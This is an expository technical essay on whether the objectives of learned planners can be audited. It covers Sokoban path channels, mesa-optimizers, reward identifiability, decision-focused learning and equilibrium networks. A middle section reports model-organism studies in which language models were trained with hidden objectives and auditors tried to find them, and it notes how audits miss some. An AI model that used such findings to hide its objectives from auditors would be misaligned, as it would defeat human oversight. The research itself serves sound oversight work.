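In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many held parts of the plan, so they didn't need probes. If a channel for "box right" is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. They identified 59 such path channels, some for moves within about ten steps and others for later moves. When they erased the information the path channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

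Because the plan was laid out so plainly, they could read much of the planning algorithm from the weights:

1. The picture of the board activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. The weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Separate weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so paths tend to run straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, so a dead end fades and another route can grow.
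4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The team tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, they turned the negative values near a wall into positive ones, and the network tried to plan a route through the wall. Over a larger set of levels, the same edit stopped a path from fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for later moves and 48.9% of the time in the channels for moves coming up soon. They suspect the second figure is lower because negative values have other uses in those channels. When they removed the weights through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

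Their account also explained why the network could fail on boards larger than those in training. On a long route, the signal fades before the two ends meet. When the team multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network could solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had failed on anything larger than 15 by 15.

Editing the path channels also gave better control than editing with the earlier probes. By the generous count, the success rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent. Four more networks with different random seeds had learned similar channels and weights. The reconstruction is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 channels and can't explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. Other kinds of network may plan differently,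 although a chess network also shows some evidence of look-ahead.

### Plans without a separate objective

The Sokoban researchers found plans in the network, but no separate part that scores them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. A probe could predict the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but they suspected the probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on. They tentatively concluded that the network didn't search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

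The 2025 study argues more confidently that the path activations act as a kind of value, because they are positive on routes to targets and negative on routes into walls, and because the path with the stronger activation wins. It therefore calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the same numbers serve as both the scores and the plan, and they do not encode all of the network's preferences.

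Longer paths don't have lower activations in the network, even though each step reduced the reward by 0.1 during training. The network usually picks the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill on the longer path and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter path.

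An auditor who knew only the training reward would have predicted the short path both times, and so would someone who had watched the agent play normal levels. The researchers predicted the behaviour correctly because they understood how the plan was growing. This is good evidence that learned search can be inspectable, in the sense that inspecting it can predict new behaviour. But they had to understand the algorithm to do this, and there was no formula for the objective that they could have handed to another auditor.

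### Finding objectives that someone has hidden

Sokoban has an obvious goal, so the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Audits of language models are a harder test. Experimenters train a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and auditors who haven't been told about it try to find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

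The best-known test was a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They had trained a model to pursue what is favoured by reward models, which are networks that score another model's outputs during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified this objective with help from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can examine individually. The result was encouraging because nobody had designed the model to make its objective easy to find.

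But success may depend on how the experimenters hid the objective. They usually take a finished model and train it further on many examples of one behaviour. This can leave traces even when the model is discussing something else. Auditors who have the original model can look for these traces by averaging the change in activity over many texts:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h_{\text{trained}}(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i) \right]$$

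Here $x_i$ is a text and $h$ is a model's internal activity on it. Researchers can then add a multiple of $\bar{d}$ to the model's activity while it writes about unrelated topics. If the model starts to mention submarines, $\bar{d}$ may represent something related to them.

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether this works equally well for different kinds of training. They trained 61 language models, each with about a billion parameters, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines in military contexts. They gave some models the usual extra training, with or without unrelated material mixed in. For others, they repeated a stage of the model's original training with the relevant data changed, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. They also trained 96 new models on the outputs of models that already had the habit.

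They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit might be easier to find however the model had learned it. They then applied four interpretability methods, including the one above. For two of the methods, another language model, which hadn't been told about the habit, used the results to guess what it was. For the other two, they scored the results by searching for words related to the habit, which real auditors couldn't do without already knowing what the habit was.

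The results varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. Models that had learned the habit during the repeated stage of original training were often harder to read than those given the usual extra training, and the students were generally much harder still. Apart from this, no kind of training consistently made models easier or harder to read across habits, methods and types of model. Sparse autoencoders were little help here, although they had helped in the 2025 game.

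These models were small, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive people, so the study doesn't show that auditors would miss a dangerous objective in a larger model. But it does weaken the case that auditors who found a planted objective would also find one that arose by itself, since an objective that arose by itself would probably be harder to find.

### What an audit costs and how certain it is

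A programmer can find RoboJEPA's one-line objective in a few minutes. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, but researchers needed six years and several studies to go from noticing that it seemed to plan to partly explaining how. Some of that work now takes less effort. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a simple program to label the channels of their four extra networks. When they checked it against their own labels for the first network, it identified the box and agent channels moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7% (F1 penalises both missed channels and false alarms). In the language model audits, another model generates the guesses, so an audit needs little human time once set up.

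Certainty that there is no other objective is harder to automate. Someone who reads a cost function in code can see every term and knows there are no others. If an auditor finds no hidden objective in a language model, there may be none, or the auditor may have used the wrong method. The models trained by Szablewski and colleagues all had a habit to find, and some methods missed it in some of the models.

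An auditor can be certain of what code does by reading it, but has to interpret learned parts, such as RoboJEPA's encoder or LeCun's critic, with the same tools used for an ordinary network.

A fair comparison would give networks with and without a built-in optimizer the same task and the same hidden preference, then measure how long auditors took to find it and how well they could predict behaviour on new levels. None of the Sokoban studies did this. Guez and colleagues did train networks with built-in planning structures on the same levels, but compared only how well they played:

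| Network | Planning structure | Levels solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' recurrent network | None | 99% |
| Large convolutional network (ResNet) | None | 96% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model | 84% |
| ATreeC | Builds a tree of predicted states | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Value iteration | 56% |

The value iteration network did much better at finding a path on a 32-by-32 map than it did in Sokoban. It solved 97% of the map levels, compared with 99% for the recurrent network, and it learned faster at first, solving 80% after a million steps when the recurrent network solved 30%. Its planner assigns a value to each square, which suits a task where only the agent's position changes. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square also depends on where all four boxes are. An auditor who chose the more readable planner would therefore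 have lost very little performance on the map but a great deal in Sokoban.

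## Whether training fixes a unique objective

A different objective might have produced the same outputs as the one an auditor reads in a trained argmin layer. In the training mazes, for example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" produced the same outputs. An objective is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely, apart from changes that make no difference.

### Changes that leave the argmin alone

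Take the route planner choosing between trips of 22, 25 and 31 minutes. It would choose the same route with any of these scores:

| Change to the objective | Example | Scores for the three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Double every score | 44, 50, 62 |
| Add a constant | Add 10 minutes for parking | 32, 35, 41 |
| Apply an increasing function | Square every score | 484, 625, 961 |
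| Keep the solution at the same corner | Rescore the losing routes | 22, 90, 26 |

The constant can differ between trips, but it must be the same for every route on a given trip. The last row is about constraints. In a linear program, the allowed region has flat sides, and the solution is normally at a corner. That corner stays optimal while the objective changes within a certain range. In the route example, each route is a corner. The money-dividing layer was at a corner when it gave all the money to the first project.

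An increasing function is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of options only if it is applied to their totals. Suppose one route has two roads of 5 minutes each and another has roads of 1 and 8 minutes. The second route is faster, at 9 minutes rather than 10. If we square the time for each road before adding, the totals are 50 and 65, and the first route wins. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, similarly, applying an increasing function to the reward at each step doesn't generally preserve the best policy.

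Some of these changes are harmless only until someone edits the system. If the 22-minute route closes, a planner with the scores in the last row will choose the 31-minute route over the 25-minute one. Rescaling the cost can also matter. The cart planner with the cost $(u-1)^2$ and a guardrail weight of 9 stopped at 0.82. Training could equally have produced $9(u-1)^2$, which has the same argmin by itself, but with the same guardrail the cart would stop at 0.9. Training on decisions doesn't determine the scale of a learned cost, so an engineer has to check that scale when adding a handwritten penalty.

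### Two controllers that act alike

When a controller has both a learned cost and a learned world model, an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Suppose a controller sees a position $x$ and wants to bring it to zero. It believes that an action $u$ will lead to $ax + bu$, and it pays $r$ for effort:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; (ax + bu)^2 + ru^2 = -\frac{ab}{b^2 + r}\,x$$

The formula comes from setting the derivative, $2b(ax+bu) + 2ru$, to zero. Now compare two sets of learned numbers:

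| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| World model | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 2$, $b = 1$ |
| Cost of effort | $r = 1$ | $r = 3$ |
| Action | $-x/2$ | $-x/2$ |
| Predicted next position | $0.5x$ | $1.5x$ |
| Action after $b$ changes to 2 | $-0.4x$ | $-0.57x$ |

Controllers A and B cannot be distinguished by their actions, however long the record. But B penalizes effort three times as heavily, and it predicts that the position will get worse where A predicts improvement. With $b = 1$, every $a$ above 0.5 gives the same actions if $r = 2a - 1$, so infinitely many controllers act this way.

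If the real system has $a = 1$, B's high cost of effort compensates for a bad world model, and an auditor who took it for a preference would be mistaken. The same thing can happen in far more complicated systems. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves that, under a condition that keeps the values finite, a controller with an imperfect model and a short horizon can still act optimally in the real system if its designer chooses suitable costs for each step and for the end of the plan. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) defines an optimal predictive model by the decisions it leads to, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a model to qualify.

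Inspection is still useful, but the auditor has to read the cost and the world model together. An auditor who reads all three numbers in B can calculate that it will choose $-0.57x$ after an engineer fits a motor twice as strong and updates $b$. But nobody can learn from the old data whether $-0.57x$ is the right action, because an expert whose past actions match B's perfectly might behave like A with the new motor.

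### What imitation experiments recovered

The controller experiments in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* give some idea of how often training finds the true parameters. In one experiment, a learner had the same cost, action limits and five-step horizon as an expert, and had to find the 18 numbers in the expert's linear world model by adjusting its own model to make its plans match the expert's. Eight runs started from different random models, and four of them recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly.

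The other four runs got stuck at local minima of the training loss, and their models ended up far from the true one. These models didn't reproduce the expert's behaviour, so they aren't alternative explanations of it. An engineer could have spotted these runs by their remaining error and started again. A and B are a harder problem because both have zero error.

In experiments with a pendulum and with a pole balanced on a cart, Amos, Jimenez and colleagues gave the learner the form of the cost and the dynamics, but not the masses, lengths, goal state or cost weights. In many cases, the learner recovered the expert's true cost and dynamics from actions alone. Learning the weights and the goal at the same time was unstable, so the team alternated between them every ten passes through the data. This method cannot recover the overall size of the weights, because doubling the whole cost changes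 no action.

In the last experiment, the expert's pendulum had friction and a wind-like force that the learner's equations left out, so no choice of mass and length could be right. Fitting these two values to the observed movements gave slightly better predictions of the next state, while training them on the expert's actions gave better imitation. Someone who inspected the better imitator would find the mass and length that best made up for the missing forces.

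East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, saw the cost itself fail to converge. Their controller learned to keep ten vehicles in formation from an expert's examples. It knew the dynamics exactly and had to learn 28 cost weights, one for each state variable and action. The learned weights generally didn't approach the expert's, but all the controllers kept the vehicles a safe distance apart and brought them to the correct spacing. East and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights have the same minimiser, so a growing gap between learned and true weights doesn't necessarily mean that the learned cost is wrong. (Their measure of the gap would count even a doubling of every weight as an error.)

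In another of their experiments, the cost was known and the controller had to learn how seven masses on springs would move. The imitation error fell to a low value every time, and the learned model was usually close to the truth. With a horizon of only two steps, though, the model was wrong for two of the seven systems. Those two controllers still stabilised the mass from a new starting point, but no longer guaranteed that it would stay within its position limits. So training can reach a low imitation error with a wrong model, and that model can affect how the controller behaves in new situations.

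Longer plans can help narrow the candidates because they contain more information. Suppose the controller in the table plans two steps instead of one, adding up the squared positions and the cost of effort over both. With $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $r = 1$, its plan is $-0.6x$ followed by $-0.2x$, and B's plan is different. But $a = 2.6$, $b = 1$ and $r = 25$ also gives $-0.6x$ followed by $-0.2x$. Seeing the whole plan reduces a continuous line of candidates to two, whose predictions of the next position differ by a factor of five.

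### Good decisions from inaccurate costs

In the examples so far, training on actions left the objective ambiguous. A popular method in operations research accepts this on purpose. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider a model that predicts a list of costs $\hat{c}$, such as the travel time on each road, and a solver that uses it to choose a decision $w^*(\hat{c})$. Instead of the usual squared error, they propose measuring how much the resulting decision costs compared with the best one:

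$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - \min_{w \in S} c^\top w$$

Here $c$ is the true cost and $S$ is the set of allowed decisions. This quantity is the decision regret. Suppose that two roads really take 10 and 12 minutes, and compare two predictions:

| Predicted minutes | Squared error | Choice | Regret | Regret if an 8-minute train becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11 | 3.25 | Slower road | 2 | 0 |
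| 1 and 50 | 1,525 | Faster road | 0 | 2 |

A model that predicts an absurd 1 minute for the faster road leads to a better decision than a more accurate model that ranks the roads wrongly, because the choice depends only on which road is predicted to be faster. If a train with a known travel time is added, the first model will keep sending people down the road, while the more accurate model will send them to the train. Zero regret in training therefore guarantees little about decisions that involve new options.

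Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points. The cost of each of two roads is a curved function of one input, but the model can only fit straight lines. The lines that fit the data best cross in the wrong place, so the solver often picks the wrong road. With the lines that have the lowest regret, the solver picks the right road for every training point, but those lines look nothing like the data. Many other pairs of lines would give the same regret, since they only have to cross at an input between 0.8 and 0.9.

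They also prove that, when the model isn't restricted to linear functions, a predicted cost minimises the expected regret if it has a single best decision and that decision is also best for the average true cost. Every prediction that meets this condition is therefore equally good. Without a rule for ties, a model could predict zero for everything, which ties all the decisions, and get credit for whichever was truly best. To prevent this, the definition of regret has to assume that the model picks the worst of the tied decisions, and *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) keeps this rule.

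The regret is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever the decision changes, so Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a smoother loss that is never lower than the regret. They prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the average true cost is the only prediction that minimises this loss. The proof requires the costs to vary over all possible values, symmetrically around an average that has a single best decision. A different training loss can therefore restore uniqueness while still focusing on decisions. But their stated conditions don't exclude one exception. If a driver must take exactly one of two roads, adding five minutes to both predicted times changes neither the driver's choice nor the loss, so the loss can determine only the difference between the two times. The theorem also doesn't cover models that are too simple. In the example with 20 points, the strange-looking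 lines minimise the new loss as well.

In the experiments, the advantage of training for decisions generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true costs. This is awkward for an auditor, because the method is most useful when the predicted costs are least likely to be accurate.

Recent work still uses this method and shows the same tension. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes that better predictions don't generally lead to better decisions. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains that a small error can change the decision when two options are nearly tied. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) describes a newer method whose predictions stay fairly accurate on some problems, including shortest paths. On problems where mainly the ranking of items matters, the method improves decisions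 more than predictions. When the experimenters changed the constraints in the shortest-path and portfolio problems, ordinary training on squared error gave the lowest regret, much as in the train example.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

For agents that act over many steps, mathematicians can describe exactly which objectives fit a given behaviour. Ng and Russell did this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for rewards that depend only on the current state. Suppose we know how actions lead from state to state and we see a policy $\pi$ that we assume is optimal. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a reward is consistent with $\pi$ exactly when

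$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the total discounted reward from following $\pi$ after reaching $s'$. In words, the action that the agent takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every state then has the same value. If two rewards pass, so does their sum. The data therefore never single out one reward, and any algorithm has to add some preference of its own, for instance for simple rewards.

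Skalse and colleagues extended this to rewards that may also depend on the action and the next state. One kind of change, called potential shaping, gives every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, which the agent can't influence. In the three-square corridor from the value iteration example, entering square 3 earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\Phi$ is 10 on square 2 and zero elsewhere, the modified reward is 9 for moving from square 1 to square 2 and $-9$ for moving on to square 3. The discounted total is $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$, the same as under the original reward. The agent walks to square 3 under both rewards, but an auditor who read the modified one might well conclude that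 square 3 should be avoided.

If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour is consistent with even more reward functions than potential shaping can produce, because it shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much. Behaviour that includes occasional mistakes is more informative. Skalse and colleagues analyse an agent whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with that action's value. It often chooses slightly worse actions but almost never terrible ones, so its error rates show how much worse each action is. If we know how error-prone the agent is, its behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other kind of change.

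The remaining change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 100 and $-98$, so behaviour can't show which pair is correct. If the environment then changes so that the action always leads to Y, the action earns 1 under the first pair and $-98$ under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities change for enough states and actions, a reward learned in the old environment can imply practically anything in the new one.

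They also prove that, as long as the environment stays the same, most of the common kinds of data contain enough information to compute an optimal policy, even though the data don't determine the reward. Someone who only wants a working controller may therefore never notice the ambiguity, but it becomes a problem for people who want to understand the objective or use it in a different environment.

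### When the objective becomes unique

Engineers can narrow the possibilities by fixing the form of the objective or the world model. When Look and colleagues gave a controller the true cost and the true effect of its actions, it learned a close approximation of the remaining dynamics from an expert's actions alone, in all five runs with random starts. In the two-controller example, if $b = 1$ and $r = 1$ are fixed, $a$ must be 1. Fixing $r$ alone isn't enough, because $a = 1.25$ and $b = 2$ would give the same actions. The vehicle controller also had a fixed form, but its cost still wasn't unique. Setting one weight to 1 would at least have removed the freedom to rescale the others.

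A fixed form can also make the answer unique but wrong. If an engineer fixes $b = 1$ and $r = 3$ when the expert's cost of effort is really 1, training will find $a = 2$ and match the expert perfectly. The form helps an auditor only if the engineer has good independent reasons to believe it is correct, as with the equations of a pendulum indoors. Similarly, the trick with X and Y would be ruled out if there were good reason to believe that rewards depend only on the state and action, not on what happens next.

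Observing the expert in varied environments can determine the objective without such assumptions if we know how the environments differ. Suppose we watch the expert with the normal motor and again with one twice as strong. If the actions are $-0.5x$ and $-0.4x$, then $a/(1+r) = 0.5$ and $2a/(4+r) = 0.4$, and the only solution is $a = 1$ and $r = 1$. Varying the options similarly narrows down predicted costs. If a well-informed driver prefers the road to an 11-minute train but not to a 9-minute one, the road must take between 9 and 11 minutes. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something the other doesn't. They add that most sources within one environment leave similar ambiguities, so new environments are usually more useful than new kinds of data.

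Training in more varied environments with the same discount can't rule out potential shaping, because shaping preserves the optimal policy in all of them. For the same reason, it can't cause bad behaviour in any of them. An auditor therefore only needs to make the reward readable, and can do this by rewriting it in a simpler equivalent form, as Jenner and Gleave did.

The most direct remedy is to train the learned parts on measurements of what they are supposed to represent. East and colleagues include an optional training loss term that penalises errors in predicting the next state. But the measurements have to cover more than the controller's usual behaviour. If the controller always chooses $-x/2$ and the position always becomes $0.5x$, then $a = 1.5$, $b = 2$ and $r = 2$ fit the measurements as well as A does. Doing nothing for one step would distinguish the two, because the position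 would become $x$ according to A and $1.5x$ according to the alternative.

Direct supervision can make decisions worse when the model is too simple, as with the windy pendulum. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest a weighted mixture of the two losses to avoid their strange-looking lines. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, use the prediction error to steer training, then gradually reduce its influence. They do this mainly to make training more stable, because the regret is flat in most places and changes sharply in others. A designer who cares about inspection might prefer to keep the prediction error in the loss until the end of training, even if performance is somewhat worse.

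Supervision also requires something to measure, and engineers can't directly measure how much a driver dislikes an unpaved road. They can instead ask people to compare pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step exactly, given unlimited comparisons between pieces of every length and people whose mistakes follow a known formula. Real people rarely follow the assumed formula exactly, so the recovered reward will partly reflect the engineers' assumptions about how people make mistakes.

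## Whether equilibrium networks have an objective at all

In the previous section, an auditor could find too many objectives that fitted the same behaviour, but an equilibrium layer may have no objective to find. Like an argmin layer, it runs a solver and outputs the solution, but the solver looks for a fixed point, a value that the layer's function maps to itself. Some equilibrium layers minimise a function that people can write down, and others don't.

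### Solving for a fixed point

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from networks that apply the same layer many times in a row. They noticed that each further application tended to change the result less. So instead of repeating the layer, they solve directly for the point where the changes would stop:

$$z^\star = f_\theta(z^\star, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the list of hidden values, and $\theta$ is the weights. Any root-finding method will do, since a fixed point is a place where $f_\theta(z, x) - z$ equals zero. Bai and colleagues use Broyden's method, which resembles Newton's method but approximates the derivatives. Implicit differentiation then gives the gradient of the training loss $\ell$:

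$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^\star} \left( I - \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z^\star} \right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

For a layer with one hidden value and $f(z, x) = wz + x$, setting $w = 0.5$ and $x = 1$ gives the fixed point $z^\star = 2$. The formula gives a derivative of $2/(1 - 0.5) = 4$ with respect to $w$. Raising $w$ to 0.51 should raise the fixed point by about 0.04, which matches the new value of 2.041.

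This cut memory use by up to 88% in the language modelling experiments, often with slightly better results than comparable ordinary networks. Some earlier research on fixed points had used small networks with symmetric weights, which minimise an energy function. Bai and colleagues dropped the symmetry requirement, so their networks are not guaranteed to have an objective.

### Making the fixed point unique

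A fixed-point equation may have no solution, or several. With $w = 1$ in the example above, the equation becomes $z = z + 1$. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a way to rule this out for layers of the form

$$z^\star = \sigma(Wz^\star + Ux + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There is exactly one fixed point if $I - W$ is strongly monotone, meaning that $v^\top (I - W) v \ge m \lVert v \rVert^2$ for every vector $v$ and some positive $m$. Training would normally break this condition sooner or later, so they construct $W$ from two other matrices:

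$$W = (1 - m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top$$

Gradient descent can change $A$ and $B$ freely, and $W$ will always satisfy the condition.

The fixed point can exist even if repeating the layer would never reach it. For example, with $W = -2$, a constant input of 3 and no $\sigma$, the fixed point is 1, but repeating the layer from zero gives 3, $-3$, 9 and so on. If each step moves only 30% of the way to the layer's output, the values are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which approach the fixed point. Winston and Kolter use a faster method that is also guaranteed to reach the fixed point in their networks. When they tried to train ordinary equilibrium networks with the same structure as one of theirs, all the ordinary networks diverged within a few passes through the data.

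An auditor of such a network knows that each input has exactly one output, but this doesn't imply that the output optimizes any objective.

### The symmetry test

Suppose that a network does minimise some smooth function $E$ of its hidden values. At the minimum, the gradient of $E$ is zero. At a fixed point, $z - f(z, x)$ is zero. So the natural thing to check is whether these are the same, that is, whether

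$$z - f(z, x) = \nabla_z E(z, x)$$

for some $E$. If they are, the derivative of the $i$-th component of $z - f$ with respect to $z_j$ is a second derivative of $E$. The order of differentiation makes no difference to a second derivative, so swapping $i$ and $j$ must give the same number. The matrix of these derivatives, called the Jacobian, therefore has to be symmetric. The converse is also true if the domain is simply connected, which roughly means that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it.

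Two small networks show the difference. Both compute $f(z) = Wz + x$ with $x = (1, 0)$, but their weights are

$$W_{\text{sym}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{skew}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The symmetric network has its fixed point at $(4/3, 2/3)$, and it passes the test. The function it minimises is

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} z_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 z_2 - z_1$$

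A person can read this formula. The squared terms keep both values small, the product term favours values that are large together, and the last term is the input, which pushes $z_1$ up. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the updates move to $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1.25, 0.5)$, while $E$ falls from 0 to $-0.5$, $-0.625$ and $-0.656$, approaching its minimum of $-0.667$.

The skew network's updates spiral in towards its fixed point at $(0.8, 0.4)$. Raising $z_1$ raises $z_2$, but raising $z_2$ lowers $z_1$, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric. If $z - f$ were the gradient of an energy, integrating it around any closed path would give zero, because the energy is the same at the start and end. Around the square with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, the integral is $-1$, so the update doesn't follow the gradient of any energy.

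Yet the skew network satisfies Winston and Kolter's condition, with $m = 1$ and $A = 0$. Its weights are just the $B - B^\top$ part of their formula.

A network that fails the test can still solve an optimization problem in a different form. Suppose we put a ReLU around the symmetric network and change the input to $(1, -1)$. The fixed point is now $(1, 0)$. At that point the ReLU stops $z_1$ from influencing $z_2$, but $z_2$ can still influence $z_1$, so the Jacobian is no longer symmetric. But $(1, 0)$ still minimises $E(z) + z_2$ among all points with no negative coordinates. More generally, Winston and Kolter rewrite the fixed-point equation so that $\sigma$ becomes a separate convex term. An auditor can then check whether $W$ is symmetric, and if it is, there is an explicit convex objective.

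Their most accurate network also fails this check. It processes images at several resolutions and sends information from each resolution to the next but not back, so its $W$ is not symmetric.

### Why the residual doesn't count

Someone could object that every equilibrium network minimises something, namely the squared residual:

$$\lVert z - f(z, x) \rVert^2$$

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. Any equation can be turned into a minimisation problem in the same way. Look and colleagues do this with Kepler's equation, which relates a planet's position in its orbit to the time, by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. This is useful for solving the equation, but it is not evidence that planets have the objective of making the two sides equal.

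An auditor who knows that an equilibrium network minimises its residual knows only that it outputs a fixed point, which was already clear from the architecture. The formula for the residual contains the whole of $f$, so it is no easier to understand than the network. Every equilibrium network can also be described this way, so the description doesn't distinguish one from another.

The residual can also give wrong predictions. Suppose an auditor holds $z_2$ at zero and lets the rest of the network settle. In both small networks, $z_1$ settles at 1. Minimising the energy of the symmetric network with $z_2 = 0$ also gives 1, but minimising the squared residual gives 0.8 for either network. So the energy describes what each part of the symmetric network does when someone interferes with another part, whereas the residual describes only where the undisturbed network settles.

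The skew network's distance from $(0.8, 0.4)$ halves with every update, but treating that distance as the objective has the same flaws. It wrongly predicts 0.8 when $z_2$ is held at zero, and writing it down requires knowing the output in advance.

### Denoisers that minimise nothing

Researchers in image restoration learned about this problem from algorithms that already worked well. To sharpen a blurred photograph, a program can look for an image that explains the photograph and also looks realistic:

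$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert y - Ax \rVert^2 + R(x)$$

Here $y$ is the photograph, $A$ describes the blur, and $R$, the regulariser, penalises unrealistic images. Nobody knows how to write a good $R$ by hand, but there are excellent denoisers, programs that remove random noise from images. Romano, Elad and Milanfar therefore proposed a method called regularization by denoising, which builds a regulariser from a denoiser $f$:

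$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} x^\top \left( x - f(x) \right)$$

Their algorithms use $x - f(x)$ as its gradient, and they gave state-of-the-art results.

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, showed that this explanation of the algorithms was wrong for most denoisers in use. The formula for the gradient requires a symmetric Jacobian. If a denoiser lacks one, no other regulariser can rescue the explanation, because no function at all has $x - f(x)$ as its gradient. They measured the asymmetry of six denoisers on 17 small image patches:

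$$e = \frac{\lVert J - J^\top \rVert^2}{\lVert J \rVert^2}$$

where $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian and the norms add up the squares of all entries. On this scale $W_{\text{sym}}$ scores 0 and $W_{\text{skew}}$ scores 4, the maximum.

| Denoiser | Asymmetry |
|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | about $5 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| DnCNN (neural network) | 0.017 |
| TNRD (neural network) | 0.038 |
| Non-local means | 0.25 |
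| BM3D | 1.22 |
| Median filter | 1.50 |

Only wavelet thresholding passed. The review *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) repeats the theorem and the conclusion that most real-world denoisers, including deep networks, do not meet its condition.

The two neural networks came fairly close to symmetry, but this doesn't show that they approximately minimise the proposed objective. For DnCNN, the squared error in the supposed formula for the gradient was 1.76 times the squared size of the true gradient. This was partly because the formula also requires the denoiser to respond proportionally when the whole image gets slightly brighter, and DnCNN didn't do this accurately enough. In a test with the median filter, the algorithm settled at its fixed point as expected, but the cost it was supposed to minimise didn't go down.

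An auditor reading the original description would have found a short, explicit formula for the objective and a program with excellent results, but neither was evidence that the program minimised the formula.

### Building in the symmetry

Designers can choose an architecture that has to pass the test. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, do this by using the same weights twice:

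$$z^\star = W^\top \sigma(Wz^\star + Ux + b)$$

Whatever influence $W$ gives one hidden value over another, $W^\top$ gives back. They prove that if $W$ is not too large, the fixed point minimises an explicit convex function. A simple function with the same minimum is

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert z \rVert^2 - \sum_i s\!\left( (Wz + Ux + b)_i \right)$$

where $s$ is the integral of $\sigma$, since differentiating it gives exactly $z - W^\top \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$.

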